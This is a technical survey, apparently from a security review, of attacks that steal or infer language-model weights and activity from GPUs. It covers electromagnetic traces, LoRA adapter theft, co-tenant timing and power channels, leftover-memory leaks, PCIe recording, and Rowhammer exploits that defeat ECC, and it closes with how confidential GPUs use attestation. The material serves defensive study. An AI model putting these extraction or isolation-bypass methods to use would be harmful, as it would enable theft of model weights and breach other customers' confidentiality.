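| All of Llama 3.2 1B | 1.24 billion | 11,800 years | 12 years |
| Large adapter (rank 16, seven matrices per block) | 11.3 million | 107 years | 39 days |
| Small adapter (rank 8, two matrices per block) | 852,000 | 8 years | 3 days |

These figures are only an illustration, because the rate comes from a different model on a different device. Faster GPUs and better software would reduce them. They could also be too low, because the five-minute rate is for 8-bit weights that the attacker could isolate, with 256 candidates each, and it excludes the time lost to wrong guesses. Dividing the work among machines would help only up to a point, because the attacker needs one layer's weights to calculate the next layer's inputs.

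Recording time doesn't grow in the same way. *BarraCUDA*'s 16-bit attack used one set of traces, recorded with random known inputs, for all the weights. A single run of a language model also uses nearly all its weights, so one set of recordings could in principle be used for millions of them, if it captured every layer clearly enough.

### Stealing only the adapter

The two smaller targets in the table are LoRA adapters, the small corrections that developers train for an open model. An adapted matrix W′ is the original matrix W plus the product of two thin ones:

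W′ = W + BA.

If W has m rows and n columns, then B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The adapter therefore has r(m + n) weights instead of the mn in W, and the rank r is usually small.

Llama 3.2 1B has 16 blocks, each with its own query and value matrices. The query matrix W_q is 2,048 × 2,048, so a rank-8 correction to it has 8 × (2,048 + 2,048) = 32,768 weights. The value matrix W_v is 512 × 2,048, so its correction has 8 × (512 + 2,048) = 20,480. Over 16 blocks, the corrections total 851,968 weights, less than 0.1% of the model.

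Many adapters are larger. Those in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) had rank 16 and covered seven matrices in every layer of a Qwen model. On Llama 3.2 1B, an adapter of the same design would have about 11.3 million weights, 13 times as many as the small adapter.

*Kraken* claims that an attacker needs to steal only the adapter. This is true if the developer used LoRA and the attacker has the exact original model. If the developer retrained all the weights, there is no small set of weights to steal. Identifying the original may also be difficult, because models can share an architecture. Meta publishes both a basic and an instruction-following version of Llama 3.2 1B, and recognising the architecture would not tell them apart. The weight statistics that *GPUBreach* used to identify a model's family wouldn't identify the exact version either, because the basic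 and chat versions of Llama 2 had the same similarity score, 0.99 out of 1.

An adapter has fewer weights, but each is as hard to recover as any other weight. The matrix A multiplies the same inputs as W, so in the first layer its inputs also come from the fixed embedding table. The far-field experiment did not test an adapter, since the three weights belonged to Llama's own matrices.

Adapters may be most exposed on phones and other devices that customers own, where an attacker can take as long as they need. *LoREnc* (2026) proposes encrypting both the original model and its adapters on such devices, but treats physical side channels as out of scope.

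The argument for attacking only the adapter also depends on how the developer runs it. If the adapter stays separate, the GPU calculates Wx and B(Ax) and adds the results, so the numbers in A and B pass through its arithmetic units, where they could leak. But a developer can calculate W + BA once, in advance, and load only the result, which saves work on every token and keeps A and B off the GPU. All 4.2 million entries of each query matrix may then differ slightly from the published ones.

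*Kraken* does not discuss merging, but merging wouldn't necessarily force the attacker to recover every entry. An attacker can generally work out a rank-8 change to a matrix from eight of its rows and eight of its columns. For a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix, that is 32,704 entries, almost exactly as many as the adapter has. The attacker also knows that each merged weight is probably close to its published value, which leaves fewer candidates to consider.

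The candidates left on that list are close neighbours, which are the hardest for the attacker to tell apart. Merging also rounds the weights to the nearest 16-bit value. In the format Llama uses, neighbouring values differ by 0.4% to 0.8%, so rounding would distort or erase many small corrections. The attacker would need more than the minimum number of entries to average out these errors, and one badly wrong entry could spoil the reconstruction. Merging therefore makes the attack harder, but the model is still less protected than one with a billion secret weights.

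### What quantization gives away

Developers often quantize a model, which means storing its weights as small integers to save memory. A common method is to divide the weights into blocks and scale each block so that the weight with the largest magnitude becomes the largest integer the format allows. With 8 bits, for example, the integers might run from −127 to 127.

Horvath and colleagues point out that the attacker therefore knows, before measuring anything, that every block contains at least one weight at an extreme, −127 or 127. For open models, the block size is often public too.

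The attacker still doesn't know which weight in the block is extreme, so they learn little. If all 255 values were equally likely, about 40% of random blocks of 64 weights would contain an extreme value. Knowing that a block contains one would remove only one to two bits of uncertainty out of about 512. Real weights cluster around zero, so the exact figure would differ.

The shorter list of candidates helps the attacker far more. An 8-bit weight has at most 256 possible values and a 4-bit weight has 16, compared with 5,106 in the far-field experiment. Eight 4-bit weights have about 4.3 billion combinations, so an attacker could consider guessing all the weights in an eight-weight sum together, without choosing the inputs or holding part of the sum constant. Some software converts the integers back to 16-bit numbers before multiplying, and the attacker would then also need each block's scale.

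Quantization is already normal on small devices. The Llama model that Alhalawani and colleagues ran on a Raspberry Pi stored most of its weights at about 4 bits. A thief who recovered such weights would have a working model, but not the more precise original.

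## What can another user of the same GPU or server learn?

A co-tenant can use only software. By timing their own programs and reading the power draw that a GPU reports, researchers have identified which model another user is running and estimated how long its answers are. None of the attacks in this section recovered a language model's weights, and the way GPUs multiply matrices makes that unlikely to change soon.

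### From delays to an architecture

The attacker runs a small program, often called a spy, that repeats one task and records how long each repetition takes. The times are nearly constant on an idle machine, but rise when the victim's program competes for the same part of the hardware. These times form a trace, but a much coarser one than an antenna records. The attacks below took between 7 and about 16,000 readings per second, while a GPU's clock ticks more than a billion times per second.

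Such a trace can still reveal a model's structure because layers differ in how much work they do. A large matrix multiplication occupies the GPU for a long time and reads a lot of memory, while a normalisation step, which only rescales a layer's results, finishes quickly. The trace therefore shows a sequence of long and short stretches of activity, which get longer as layers get wider and more numerous as layers are added.

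These patterns are noisy, so attackers train a classifier on labelled traces from their own hardware, much as Maia and colleagues did with their magnetic sensor. The classifier then gives the victim's trace the best-fitting label, which can be a whole model, such as VGG-16, or one property, such as the number of layers. It can only return labels it was trained on, so if a company's closed model has a new design, the classifier will name whichever candidate looks most similar.

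### Programs that take turns on one GPU

The early attacks relied on performance counters, which count events such as cache misses to help programmers find out why their code is slow. In 2018, Naghibijouybari and colleagues used them to infer the number of neurons in a small network running on the same GPU, and NVIDIA responded by restricting the counters to administrators. According to *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, by Kim, Lim and colleagues, Wei and colleagues got around this in *Leaky DNN* (2020) by installing an older driver, without the restriction, in the attacker's own virtual machine. From there they inferred the layer settings of three networks, including VGG-16, while another virtual machine was training them on the same GPU. The attack is now mostly of historical interest because newer GPUs often disable the counters or reserve them for administrators.

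*TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, a USENIX Security 2026 paper, describes an attack that only requires measuring time. By default, different users' programs take turns on an NVIDIA GPU, in what are called time slices. Each program has the whole GPU to itself during its turn, so programs never compete for the arithmetic units, but each can measure how long it waits between turns. Kim and colleagues found that a turn lasts at most about 2 milliseconds on three consumer cards (the RTX 2080 Ti, 3080 and 4090), and that a program with less to do gives the GPU back sooner.

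Their spy runs an empty loop that lasts slightly longer than one turn, so the GPU interrupts it once to let the victim run. This gives

measured time = spy's own running time + victim's turn + about 0.2 ms of overhead.

The spy's running time is fixed, so any change in the total time reflects a change in the length of the victim's turn. The attack needs only an ordinary user account. Dividing memory and caches between users doesn't stop it, because the spy barely uses either.

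The victims were 20 well-known image networks in training. VGG-13 has two more layers than VGG-11, and its pattern stretched over more measurements. Adding a normalisation step after each layer produced an extra group of shorter turns. The classifier's F1 score, which penalises both wrong and missed identifications, averaged 94.4%, compared with about 5% for guessing. The score hardly changed when the victim trained on different photographs from those the attacker had used for practice. Other programs running on the GPU lowered it more, to 86% when the attacker had practised with the same number of background programs and to as little as 50% when that number changed.

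Kim and colleagues call this "model recovery", but the attacker learns only a model's name from a list of 20. They tested the attack during training, which repeats the same steps thousands of times and so gives an attacker many attempts, but not while a model was answering users' requests.

One recommended defence is Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which NVIDIA offers on some of its data-centre cards. MIG divides a GPU into partitions, each with its own streaming multiprocessors and its own share of the cache and memory. Programs in different partitions run at the same time, so there are no turns for an attacker to measure. This should block the attack as long as the attacker can't get into the victim's partition. However, the partitions still share some parts of the machine.

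### Links between GPUs

When a model is split across several GPUs, a spy that sends its own data over the same NVLink connection can detect the congestion caused by the model's traffic. Zhang and colleagues used this congestion to build covert channels and side channels in *NVBleed* (2025). *Spy in the GPU-box* (2023) instead used contention for a cache on another GPU, and Mohammadi and colleagues report that this attack obtained information about a model running there.

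Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, who earlier co-wrote *NVBleed*, explain the limits of this approach in *PAGE404* (2026). They write that NVLink congestion shows only the overall pattern of communication between GPUs. The attack also requires traffic heavy enough to fill the link, which is harder to achieve as links get faster. NVIDIA says that customers who don't trust each other do not share NVLink. Where that is true, a spy can't use this channel.

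### Power and temperature readings

NVIDIA's standard monitoring tool lets ordinary users read a GPU's power draw and temperature. These readings cover the whole card, including any other customer's workload. *Energon* used power and temperature readings taken from an A40 data-centre GPU seven times per second for two minutes.

The translation models tested have an encoder, which reads the sentence once, and a decoder, which then produces the translation word by word. In a preliminary test on a laptop GPU, the encoder raised the power draw by a few watts. The decoder then raised it in steps, because each new word gave it a longer text to process. Models with more layers produced more steps and used more power.

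Across eight public models, the classifier identified the right family 89% of the time on average, but four of the eight belonged to the T5 family, so always answering "T5" would have been right half the time. *Energon* also reports 100% accuracy in identifying the number of layers or attention heads (parallel units that relate words to each other) within a family, though there were only two candidates for Meta's models and four for T5. A test on nine models that the researchers built is more convincing. They identified the number of heads every time, and the number of layers among the 16-head models 96% of the time.

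The researchers then trained a substitute for a German-to-English translation model, using the number of layers and heads from the side channel. Its translations scored 93.5 out of 100 on BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning, and 44.1 on BLEU, which counts matching words and phrases. Both are good scores for translation, but they show little about how much the side channel helped. The attack had not recovered the width of each layer's feed-forward part, which processes each word separately. Quadrupling this width left BERTScore between 93.1 and 93.5. Since such a large change to the architecture made so little difference, most of the quality probably came from the training. *Energon* does not report results for a substitute with the wrong number of layers, which would have tested this.

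The researchers also used substitutes to fool the original models. They altered images until the images fooled a substitute for one of Google's image models, then ran them through the original. The images fooled the originals about 93% of the time across two models and two methods.

NVIDIA told the researchers that operators should turn off these readings for sensitive uses such as confidential computing and MIG, and that it was considering how much more data it could safely expose. *Energon* assumes that attacker and victim have separate MIG partitions of one card. But the experiment used an A40, which doesn't support MIG, so it doesn't establish what a customer in another partition could see.

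### Memory that moves between CPU and GPU

*PAGE404* does test separate partitions, on NVIDIA's GH200. This module joins a CPU to a GPU of the same generation as the H100, over a link fast enough for the GPU to work directly on data in CPU memory. The GPU still reads its own memory faster, so the hardware counts how often it reads each region of CPU memory. When a count reaches a threshold, NVIDIA's driver moves the data to GPU memory.

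Nazaraliyev and colleagues found that all MIG partitions share two parts of this system: the GPU's counters, of which there are only 256, and the driver. When the victim's program needs a counter, it can displace the spy's, which delays the spy's data transfer. If the driver is busy loading the victim's model or allocating memory for it, the spy's request has to wait. In both cases the spy only has to time its own data transfers, which any user can do.

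| What the victim ran | Signal | Candidates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA sample programs | Driver delays | 25 | 94% |
| Language models | Driver delays | 20 | 94% |
| Language models, at a different cloud provider | Driver delays | 20 | 72% |
| CPU programs that did not use the GPU | Driver delays | 25 | 89% |
| Small numerical programs | Counters | 10 | about 95% |

The 72% figure is probably the best guide to a real attack, because an attacker can't usually practise on the victim's own machine. For that test, the researchers trained the classifier on a GH200 at CloudLab, a research facility, and tested it on another at Lambda, a commercial provider, with a different driver version. The classifier used the burst of activity while a model loads, so the attacker's program has to be running at that time. A company that loads a model once and serves it for weeks would give an attacker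 few opportunities. The language models were all public and small, with at most about 3 billion weights. The counter-based attack worked only after the researchers changed the victim programs to keep their data in CPU memory.

*PAGE404* also estimated how much text a model had processed. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, handling one request at a time, the estimate was off by 4.6 tokens on average. The attack mostly measured the length of the answer, because the 20 prompts were all between 8 and 18 tokens long, while the answers ran from 9 to 128. The paper nevertheless describes the result partly as finding the prompt's length. The attack detected the end of an answer from the activity produced when the victim's program shut down. A server that keeps running between requests might not produce that activity.

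NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but does not consider them a security issue, because the leakage is coarse and customers who distrust each other do not share NVLink. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that their attack doesn't need a shared NVLink connection, since the contention is in the counters and the driver. This does not answer NVIDIA's point that the leakage is coarse. They accept that *PAGE404* mainly identifies programs, although they suggest that the counters could also reveal how often a victim reads a region of memory, to within 5%. NVIDIA's assessment is reasonable for a company worried about its weights, but less reasonable for a customer who chose MIG to keep others from learning what they were running.

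Other papers besides *PAGE404* have found leaks between partitions, and Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite three of them. A 2023 paper by Zhang and colleagues found that partitions share a cache of address translations, the records of where each program's data is in memory. *Behind Bars* (2026) found leakage between the supposedly separate parts of the main cache. *MIGraine* uses delays in handling missing pages of memory, and its attack works even when each customer has a separate virtual GPU with its own driver.

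### Separate GPUs in the same server

Giving each customer a whole GPU removes contention inside the chip, but the GPUs in a server still share CPU memory. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a language model on one GPU while a spy program on another timed its own reads from CPU memory. They used a workstation with two RTX 6000 Ada cards and servers with newer Blackwell cards. The spy program had no special privileges, and the GPUs had no NVLink connection.

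The delays arise in the memory controller, the circuit that handles all requests to a bank of memory. When the victim's GPU wrote to memory attached to the same controller, the spy's reads took about 336 nanoseconds longer than the normal 845. When the victim used a different controller, the difference was 0.3 nanoseconds. The delay depended mainly on how many different pages of memory the victim wrote to. A likely reason is that the machine has to look up the address of each new page, and those lookups go through the same controller.

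This attack mainly affects models that are too big for their GPU, because the server keeps some of their weights in CPU memory and sends them over as needed. In one test, about 58 GB of weights per second travelled to the GPU and about 6 GB per second of other data came back. In controlled tests, data coming back from the GPU caused a strong delay, but transfers to the GPU, the direction the weights travel, barely affected the spy's readings.

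The attack recovered the length of the model's answers. Song and colleagues measured success by rank correlation, which is 1 if the attacker puts all the answers in the right order of length. For five models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, the correlation was between 0.95 and 0.998 when the researchers fixed the answer lengths in advance. It fell to between 0.71 and 0.80 when the length was left to the model. The attacker also had to work out where each answer began and ended, which succeeded in six out of nine runs on the larger models. This step failed when requests were a second or less apart, or when the model answered two at once, which happens constantly on a busy service.

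A related attack tried to detect refusals by their length, since they are often short. On a small Qwen model, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on refusals and on answers) was 95.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. It failed on Mistral-7B, which rarely refused and answered most of the prohibited requests at full length.

The attack also failed against vLLM, widely used software for serving models, in a set-up that stored only temporary data in CPU memory. In four configurations the spy did no better than chance, probably because the model wrote to CPU memory only in short bursts. The method therefore seems to threaten mainly cheaper, slower deployments; in one successful test, the victim produced about three tokens per second. Song and colleagues planned to inform hardware and cloud companies but had not reported doing so when they released the paper.

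### Why the weights stay hidden

Identifying one model out of 20 gives an attacker about 4.3 bits of information (log₂ 20). The weights of Llama 3.2 1B take up about 20 billion bits. Even a program that already had those weights and was deliberately sending them to an accomplice would need 27 days over *PAGE404*'s fastest single-set covert channel, which carried 8,500 bits per second, and 31 years over Song and colleagues' channel, which carried 20 bits per second.

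Speed isn't the main obstacle, though. Most of these attacks detect when a program uses a resource and for how long, and in an ordinary matrix multiplication neither depends much on the weights. Suppose a matrix has n columns and the GPU stores each weight in two bytes, row by row. The weight in row i and column j, counting from zero, is then at

address = start + 2 × (n·i + j).

The formula contains the weight's position but not its value. Real GPU programs arrange the matrix in blocks, but the order still depends on the matrix's dimensions. The GPU also carries out every multiplication, including those by zero, and each takes the same number of clock cycles. Two models with the same architecture and different weights therefore read the same sequence of addresses in almost the same time. Some addresses depend on data, such as those the model reads when it looks up each token of the prompt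 in its embedding table, but an attacker who could see those lookups would learn the prompt, not the weights.

Power readings are an exception, since flipping more bits uses more energy. Power use can also affect timing, because a chip may slow its clock to stay within its power limit, and *Hertzbleed* (2022) exploited this on CPUs. But each reading in *Energon* covers about a seventh of a second, during which the GPU may perform trillions of multiplications, so the contribution of one weight can't be distinguished from the rest.

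This argument follows from how dense multiplication works, and none of these experiments was designed to test it. *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* offers some indirect support, because the timing pattern kept repeating even though the victim's weights changed at every training step. *PAGE404* is less informative. Its 20 language models include Qwen3-0.6B and Luth-0.6B, a French-language version with the same architecture. A classifier that identified the other 18 models correctly and guessed between these two would still be 95% accurate, so the reported 94% doesn't show whether *PAGE404*'s classifier could tell them apart.

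The protection is weaker if the computation skips zeros. Developers can prune a model by setting its least important weights to zero, and software that skips those weights runs faster when there are more of them. An attacker might learn how many weights are zero, or where they are, but not the values of the rest. NVIDIA's Tensor Cores support a regular form of pruning in which two of every four weights are zero. The amount of work is the same whichever two are zero, so the running time doesn't reveal their positions.

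Skipping zeros in a layer's results is riskier, because whether a result is zero depends on the weights. Take a neuron with one input x, a weight w and a constant b, whose output is wx + b if that is positive and zero otherwise. If the chip writes only non-zero outputs to memory, an attacker who can see the writes can raise x until one appears. At that point wx + b = 0, so

w/b = −1/x.

If the output first becomes nonzero at x = 3, the weight is −b/3. Hua, Zhang and Suh used this kind of leak in 2018 against a custom chip for image networks. Mohammadi and colleagues cite such an attack as recovering both the architecture and parameters of an encrypted model from its memory accesses. The attacker must be able to choose the inputs and see individual memory accesses, which is far more than the spies above could do. Most large language models also use smoother functions that rarely produce an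 exact zero, so there are few zeros to skip.

Many large language models do skip work in another way. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains several alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small matrix called the router picks a few of them for each token. Which weights the GPU reads then depends on the values in the router. If the router prefers expert i to expert j, the attacker learns that

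(rᵢ − rⱼ)·h > 0,

where rᵢ and rⱼ are the router's rows for the two experts and h is the layer's input. Enough of these inequalities would narrow down the router's weights. But the attacker would have to know h, which after the first layers depends on weights they don't have, and would have to see which experts the GPU used for each token. The router is also only a tiny part of the model, and knowing which expert it chose reveals nothing about the weights inside that expert.

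## Which attacks read weights from memory instead of inferring them?

Some attacks copy data directly, whereas a side-channel attacker has to infer each weight from noisy measurements. Researchers have read what another program left in a GPU's memory, recorded traffic between the CPU and GPU, and corrupted GPU memory until they could read all of it. These are not side-channel attacks in the strict sense, but a single failure of isolation can expose gigabytes of weights without errors.

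### Data left behind in local memory

Each of a GPU's processing blocks has a small, fast store called local memory, where programs keep numbers they need repeatedly. *LeftoverLocals* (2024), by the security company Trail of Bits, showed that some GPUs from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm did not clear this store between programs. Another user of the same GPU could read the leftover data with a program of fewer than ten lines and no special privileges. Google also found the flaw on some Imagination GPUs. NVIDIA and Arm said their devices were unaffected, and Trail of Bits saw no leak on Intel hardware.

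The researchers demonstrated the attack on an AMD desktop card running an open language model with 7 billion weights. The attacker could recover about 2.5 MB of weights at each of the model's 33 layers, or roughly 80 MB per pass. That is less than 2% of the whole model, which takes up more than 4 GB at 5 bits per weight. Trail of Bits considered this enough to recognise a published model but not to rebuild an unknown one. Listening for longer might not help much, because the attacker sees only the data left when each step ends, which could be from the same part of the matrix every time.

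The attack did recover the chatbot's answers. The input to the model's last layer is only about 4 KB, so it fits entirely in local memory. The attacker multiplies it by the last layer's weights, which anyone can download for an open model, and gets the word the victim's model is about to produce. The stolen text had a few repeated, missing or wrong words but was easy to follow. To keep the demonstration simple, the researchers replaced one of the model software's multiplication routines with a more standard one that keeps this input in local memory. They say an attack on the original routine is possible but more complicated.

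When Trail of Bits published its findings in January 2024, Apple had fixed its A17 and M3 chips, but an M2 MacBook Air still leaked. Qualcomm had a firmware patch for some devices, Imagination had released a fix to its customers, and AMD was still investigating. The remedy is to clear local memory before any other program can run.

### Recording the link between CPU and GPU

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Hermes Attack*, considered a company that sells devices, such as surveillance cameras, containing a private model. They assumed that the CPU and the GPU were each well protected, but that the PCIe link between them was unencrypted and the customer could open the device. They inserted a protocol analyser to record all the traffic on the link.

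The recording contains the weights, but they can't be used directly. Packets arrive out of order, only 1% to 2% of the millions captured are useful, and none are labelled with the type of layer the GPU is running. The researchers therefore first ran known models on their own hardware and noted which GPU program corresponded to each type of layer. This let them identify the layers in the victim's traffic and match the weights to them.

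After the victim's model had processed a single image, the attackers could rebuild the model in 5 to 17 minutes. They did this for three image networks on three NVIDIA GeForce consumer cards. The copies had the same architecture and weights as the originals and the same accuracy on 10,000 test images. No electromagnetic attack on a GPU has produced such a copy of a complete trained network.

Zhu and colleagues did not test their attack on a language model. The main difference would be the amount of data, since the attacker would have to record the whole model as it loads, which is normally the only time the weights cross the link. Someone who owns the device can restart it to reload the model, but in a data centre the attacker would need physical access to the server at the right moment. The attack depends on the link being unencrypted, and confidential GPUs encrypt it.

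### From flipped bits to reading memory

Rowhammer is an attack that changes memory the attacker has no permission to access. Memory chips store bits as electrical charges in rows of cells. Accessing one row repeatedly in quick succession sometimes drains enough charge from adjacent rows to flip a bit.

*GPUHammer* (2025) was the first to show this on an NVIDIA graphics card, the RTX A6000 workstation model with GDDR6 memory. The University of Toronto researchers produced eight bit flips across four memory banks. They could ruin the accuracy of another user's neural network by flipping its bits, but they could not read its weights.

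Three attacks published in April 2026 used bit flips in page tables to gain read access to GPU memory: *GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown and colleagues), *GeForge* (Wan, Guo and colleagues) and *GPUBreach* (a Toronto team). Each program on a GPU uses its own set of addresses, and the page tables translate these into physical locations, which confines the program to its own data. NVIDIA's GPUs keep the tables in the same memory as other data. If an attacker can get a table placed where a bit is known to flip, the right flip lets them control the translations and so read or change anything in the GPU's memory. *GeForge* also reported more than 1,100 flips on the RTX 3060, a common desktop card.

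All three attacks can go on to take over the host computer. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), the first two work only if the machine's IOMMU, which limits the parts of CPU memory a device can reach, is off, as it is by default. *GPUBreach* works with it on because it exploits bugs in NVIDIA's driver that let a compromised GPU corrupt the driver's own data. An attacker who controls the host can take the weights from there instead of copying them from the GPU.

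### Copying a language model

*GPUBreach* copied language models' weights from GPU memory. The attacker shared an RTX A6000 with a program that kept a model loaded to answer requests. The tested models came from four open families and took up about 16 GB each. Copying one completely took about a minute and a half.

That is roughly 180 MB per second. At the same rate, reading the 2.5 GB of Llama 3.2 1B would take 14 seconds, compared with the 11,800 machine-years estimated above for extracting it from electromagnetic traces. The 14 seconds exclude the time to find a usable flip and gain access, but that time doesn't grow with the number of weights.

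Weights are also an easy target because a model can stay loaded in the same place in memory for weeks, which gives an attacker as long as they need. The same team tried to steal encryption keys that were in memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds at a time, and succeeded in 44 of 1,000 attempts.

The researchers used the copied weights only to identify each model's family and left running a stolen copy to future work. To run one, an attacker would have to work out where each matrix begins and how the software has arranged it. *CloakLM* proposes to disguise this layout. Recovering the layout looks feasible for a familiar architecture, because the copied values are exact and Zhu and colleagues solved a similar problem for PCIe traffic. However, nobody in this line of work has shown a stolen language model answering questions.

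### Whether error correction stops it

After *GPUHammer*, NVIDIA advised users to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores check bits with the data. Researchers believe that these workstation cards store one byte of check bits for each group of 16 bytes. This is enough to repair one flipped bit in the group and to detect two, but ECC can fail when three or more flip. It takes up about 6% of the memory and slows programs by up to 10%. *GPUBreach*, whose attack required ECC to be off, found two cloud providers that left it off by default on such cards.

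ECC was an effective defence as long as flips were rare. Suppose an attack causes f flips per gigabyte, scattered at random over the N ≈ 67 million groups of 16 bytes in that gigabyte. The expected number of groups with two flips is about

f²/(2N).

The *GDDRHammer* attack caused 758 flips per gigabyte on the RTX A6000. At that rate, the expected number of double flips is 0.004 per gigabyte, or about a one-in-five chance of finding any on the whole 48 GB card. The number of double flips grows with the square of the number of flips, so an attack that causes 100 times as many flips should produce 10,000 times as many double flips.

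*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) achieved an increase of that size. Memory chips are designed to detect rows under attack and refresh their neighbours, so attackers also access decoy rows to hide the ones that cause bit flips. Earlier GPU attacks accessed each decoy as often as the rows that cause flips. *GPUThor* concentrates accesses on the latter, and produced 114,488 flips per gigabyte on the RTX A6000 and 377,552 on the RTX A5000. Its headline figure of up to 500 times as many flips as *GDDRHammer* compares different cards. On the A6000, the increase is about 150-fold.

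With ECC off, the researchers found 306 double flips and two triple flips in the quarter of a gigabyte they tested on the A5000. The number of double flips was close to the 266 that the formula predicts. They could turn ECC on only for the A6000, because the cloud provider that rented them the other cards did not offer the option. With ECC on, double flips crashed the GPU about once an hour. More seriously, the researchers gained the same kind of illicit control as in the April attacks. Some triple flips got past the check. Double flips were also useful, because the GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after it detects one, and the attacker's program can use the corrupted data in that time.

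| Attack | Cards | Flips per GB, RTX A6000 | What the attacker gained | Did ECC stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GPUHammer* | RTX A6000 | 16 | Damage to another user's network | Yes |
| *GeForge* | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | 18 | GPU memory; CPU memory if the IOMMU is off | Yes |
| *GPUBreach* | RTX A6000 | 45 | GPU memory, including model weights; control of the host | Yes |
| *GDDRHammer* | GDDR6 cards including the RTX A6000 | 758 | GPU memory; CPU memory if the IOMMU is off | Yes |
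| *GPUThor* | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 114,488 | Crashes and higher privileges, even with ECC on | No, on the A6000 |

The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack took control of all four cards with ECC on, but Lin and colleagues demonstrated this only on the A6000 and did not report copying a model. An attacker reading at the speed of *GPUBreach* would get less than 2 MB in the 10 milliseconds before the GPU shut down, so a thief relying on double flips would do better to take over the host and read the weights there.

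ECC is still worth turning on. It blocks the weaker attacks and makes the strongest one easy to notice, because the attack then crashes the GPU every hour. *GPUBreach* argues for more basic changes, such as having the driver keep page tables away from users' data so that bit flips in neighbouring rows can't reach them. NVIDIA issued a security notice about *GPUThor* on 21 August 2026, and the researchers plan to release their code on 15 November.

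### Data-centre GPUs

All these flips were on cards with GDDR6, a type of memory common in workstations and gaming computers. The A100, the H100 and other large data-centre GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor. Nobody has published a successful Rowhammer attack on a GPU with HBM. *GPUHammer* tested one A100 and found no flips.

*GPU Memory Exploits*, a web page about *GDDRHammer* and *GeForge*, lists the A100 and H100 as currently unaffected. It attributes this to error correction built into their memory chips, which probably hides single bit flips. If so, bits may be flipping undetected, and an attack that flips several bits close together could still succeed. Researchers have already done this to DDR5, a type of CPU memory with similar built-in correction.

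*GPUHammer* (2025) produced two bit flips per memory bank on the A6000. About a year later, Lin and colleagues got more than 14,000 per bank on the same model of card. No one has yet tried the newer method on HBM, so the earlier negative result on the A100 is also weak evidence that those chips would resist it.

Some server cards, such as NVIDIA's L4, also use GDDR6, so the type of memory doesn't reliably distinguish workstations from data centres. *GPUBreach* found no bit flips on an L4, but the part of its attack that takes over the host worked with a simulated flip. The paper did not establish whether the attack works across MIG partitions.

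## How does a confidential GPU keep weights from the machine's operator?

On an ordinary server, the operator can copy a model's weights from the disk, from CPU memory or from the PCIe link, where Zhu and colleagues recorded them. A confidential GPU blocks all three routes. The weights arrive as an encrypted file, and the model's owner releases the key only after both the CPU and the GPU pass attestation. The weights then stay encrypted everywhere except inside those two chips and the GPU's own memory.

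### From research designs to the H100

At first, TEEs on CPUs could not include a GPU, because the operating system, which a TEE treats as untrusted, controls the GPU's driver and memory. Two research designs took that control away from the operating system. In Graviton (2018), Volos, Vaswani and Bruno gave it to the GPU's command processor, the unit that receives the host's instructions. The driver could still request memory, but the command processor blocked any request that would give one customer's protected memory to anyone else. In HIX (2019), Jang and colleagues left the GPU unchanged and modified the host's input and output hardware. They put the GPU driver inside a protected program on the CPU and locked the route from there to the GPU so that the operating system couldn't redirect it.

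*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes the limits of both Graviton and HIX. The Graviton team could test their design only by emulation because NVIDIA's GPUs are closed products. HIX does not protect against someone who physically taps the PCIe link or the GPU's memory.

NVIDIA developed confidential computing for its GPUs from a feature that protected films. Its GPUs already had a region of memory for decoded video, and any unit that read from this region, except the one that drives the screen, could not write outside it. NVIDIA adapted the idea for its Ampere GPUs, but that version kept data secret, not code, and didn't stop an attacker from altering either. The full version came with the H100, the first Hopper GPU. NVIDIA's *Confidential Compute* page dates early access to July 2023 and general access to April 2024.

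Much of the design is still undocumented. Gu and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University reconstructed it on an H100 by intercepting traffic between the drivers and the chip and comparing it with NVIDIA's patents.

### Starting the protected machine

The operator owns the hardware, so he has to turn the protection on by changing a setting stored on the GPU card and resetting the GPU. As it restarts, the GPU runs only firmware signed by NVIDIA. Code that NVIDIA built permanently into the chip checks the first piece of firmware, and each piece then checks the next before starting it. This code is a root of trust, meaning that nothing earlier can check it and the customer has to trust it. Some servers have a second root of trust, a separate Microchip controller that also checks the GPU's first firmware.

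The operator then starts a confidential virtual machine (CVM) and assigns the GPU to it. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) write in NVIDIA's white paper on this mode, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, that the CPU must support either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. They recommend the newer SEV-SNP, which also protects memory against tampering. The CPU creates a new key for each CVM and keeps it inside the CPU, where the memory controller uses it to encrypt whatever the CVM writes to its private memory. The operator can pause or stop the CVM, but if he tries to read its private memory, he gets ciphertext or an error.

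At this stage the weights are still a file on a disk. The owner encrypted the file before uploading it and has kept the key, so the operator can copy it but can't use it.

### Two reports and a key

Before releasing the key, the owner needs evidence about both chips. The CPU's attestation report contains measurements of the software that the CVM loaded at startup. Each measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes. On Intel machines, a small protected program outside the CVM signs the report with a key that Intel has certified. The owner checks the signature and compares the measurements with the values he expects.

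The GPU's report relies on a key that NVIDIA fuses into each chip during manufacture. As the GPU starts, it combines a fused secret with measurements of its firmware to produce a second key, the attestation key, which it certifies with the first key. Altered firmware would therefore produce a different attestation key. The verifier, a program inside the CVM, sends the GPU a random number and requests a report. The random number prevents anyone from answering with an old report. The GPU returns a signed report containing up to 64 measurements and the versions of its firmware and driver.

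The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key up to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, in case someone has tampered with the one the driver supplies, and checks with an NVIDIA service whether any of the others have been revoked. It then downloads NVIDIA's signed list of correct measurements for those versions and compares them one by one with the GPU's. If any measurement differs, the GPU fails verification.

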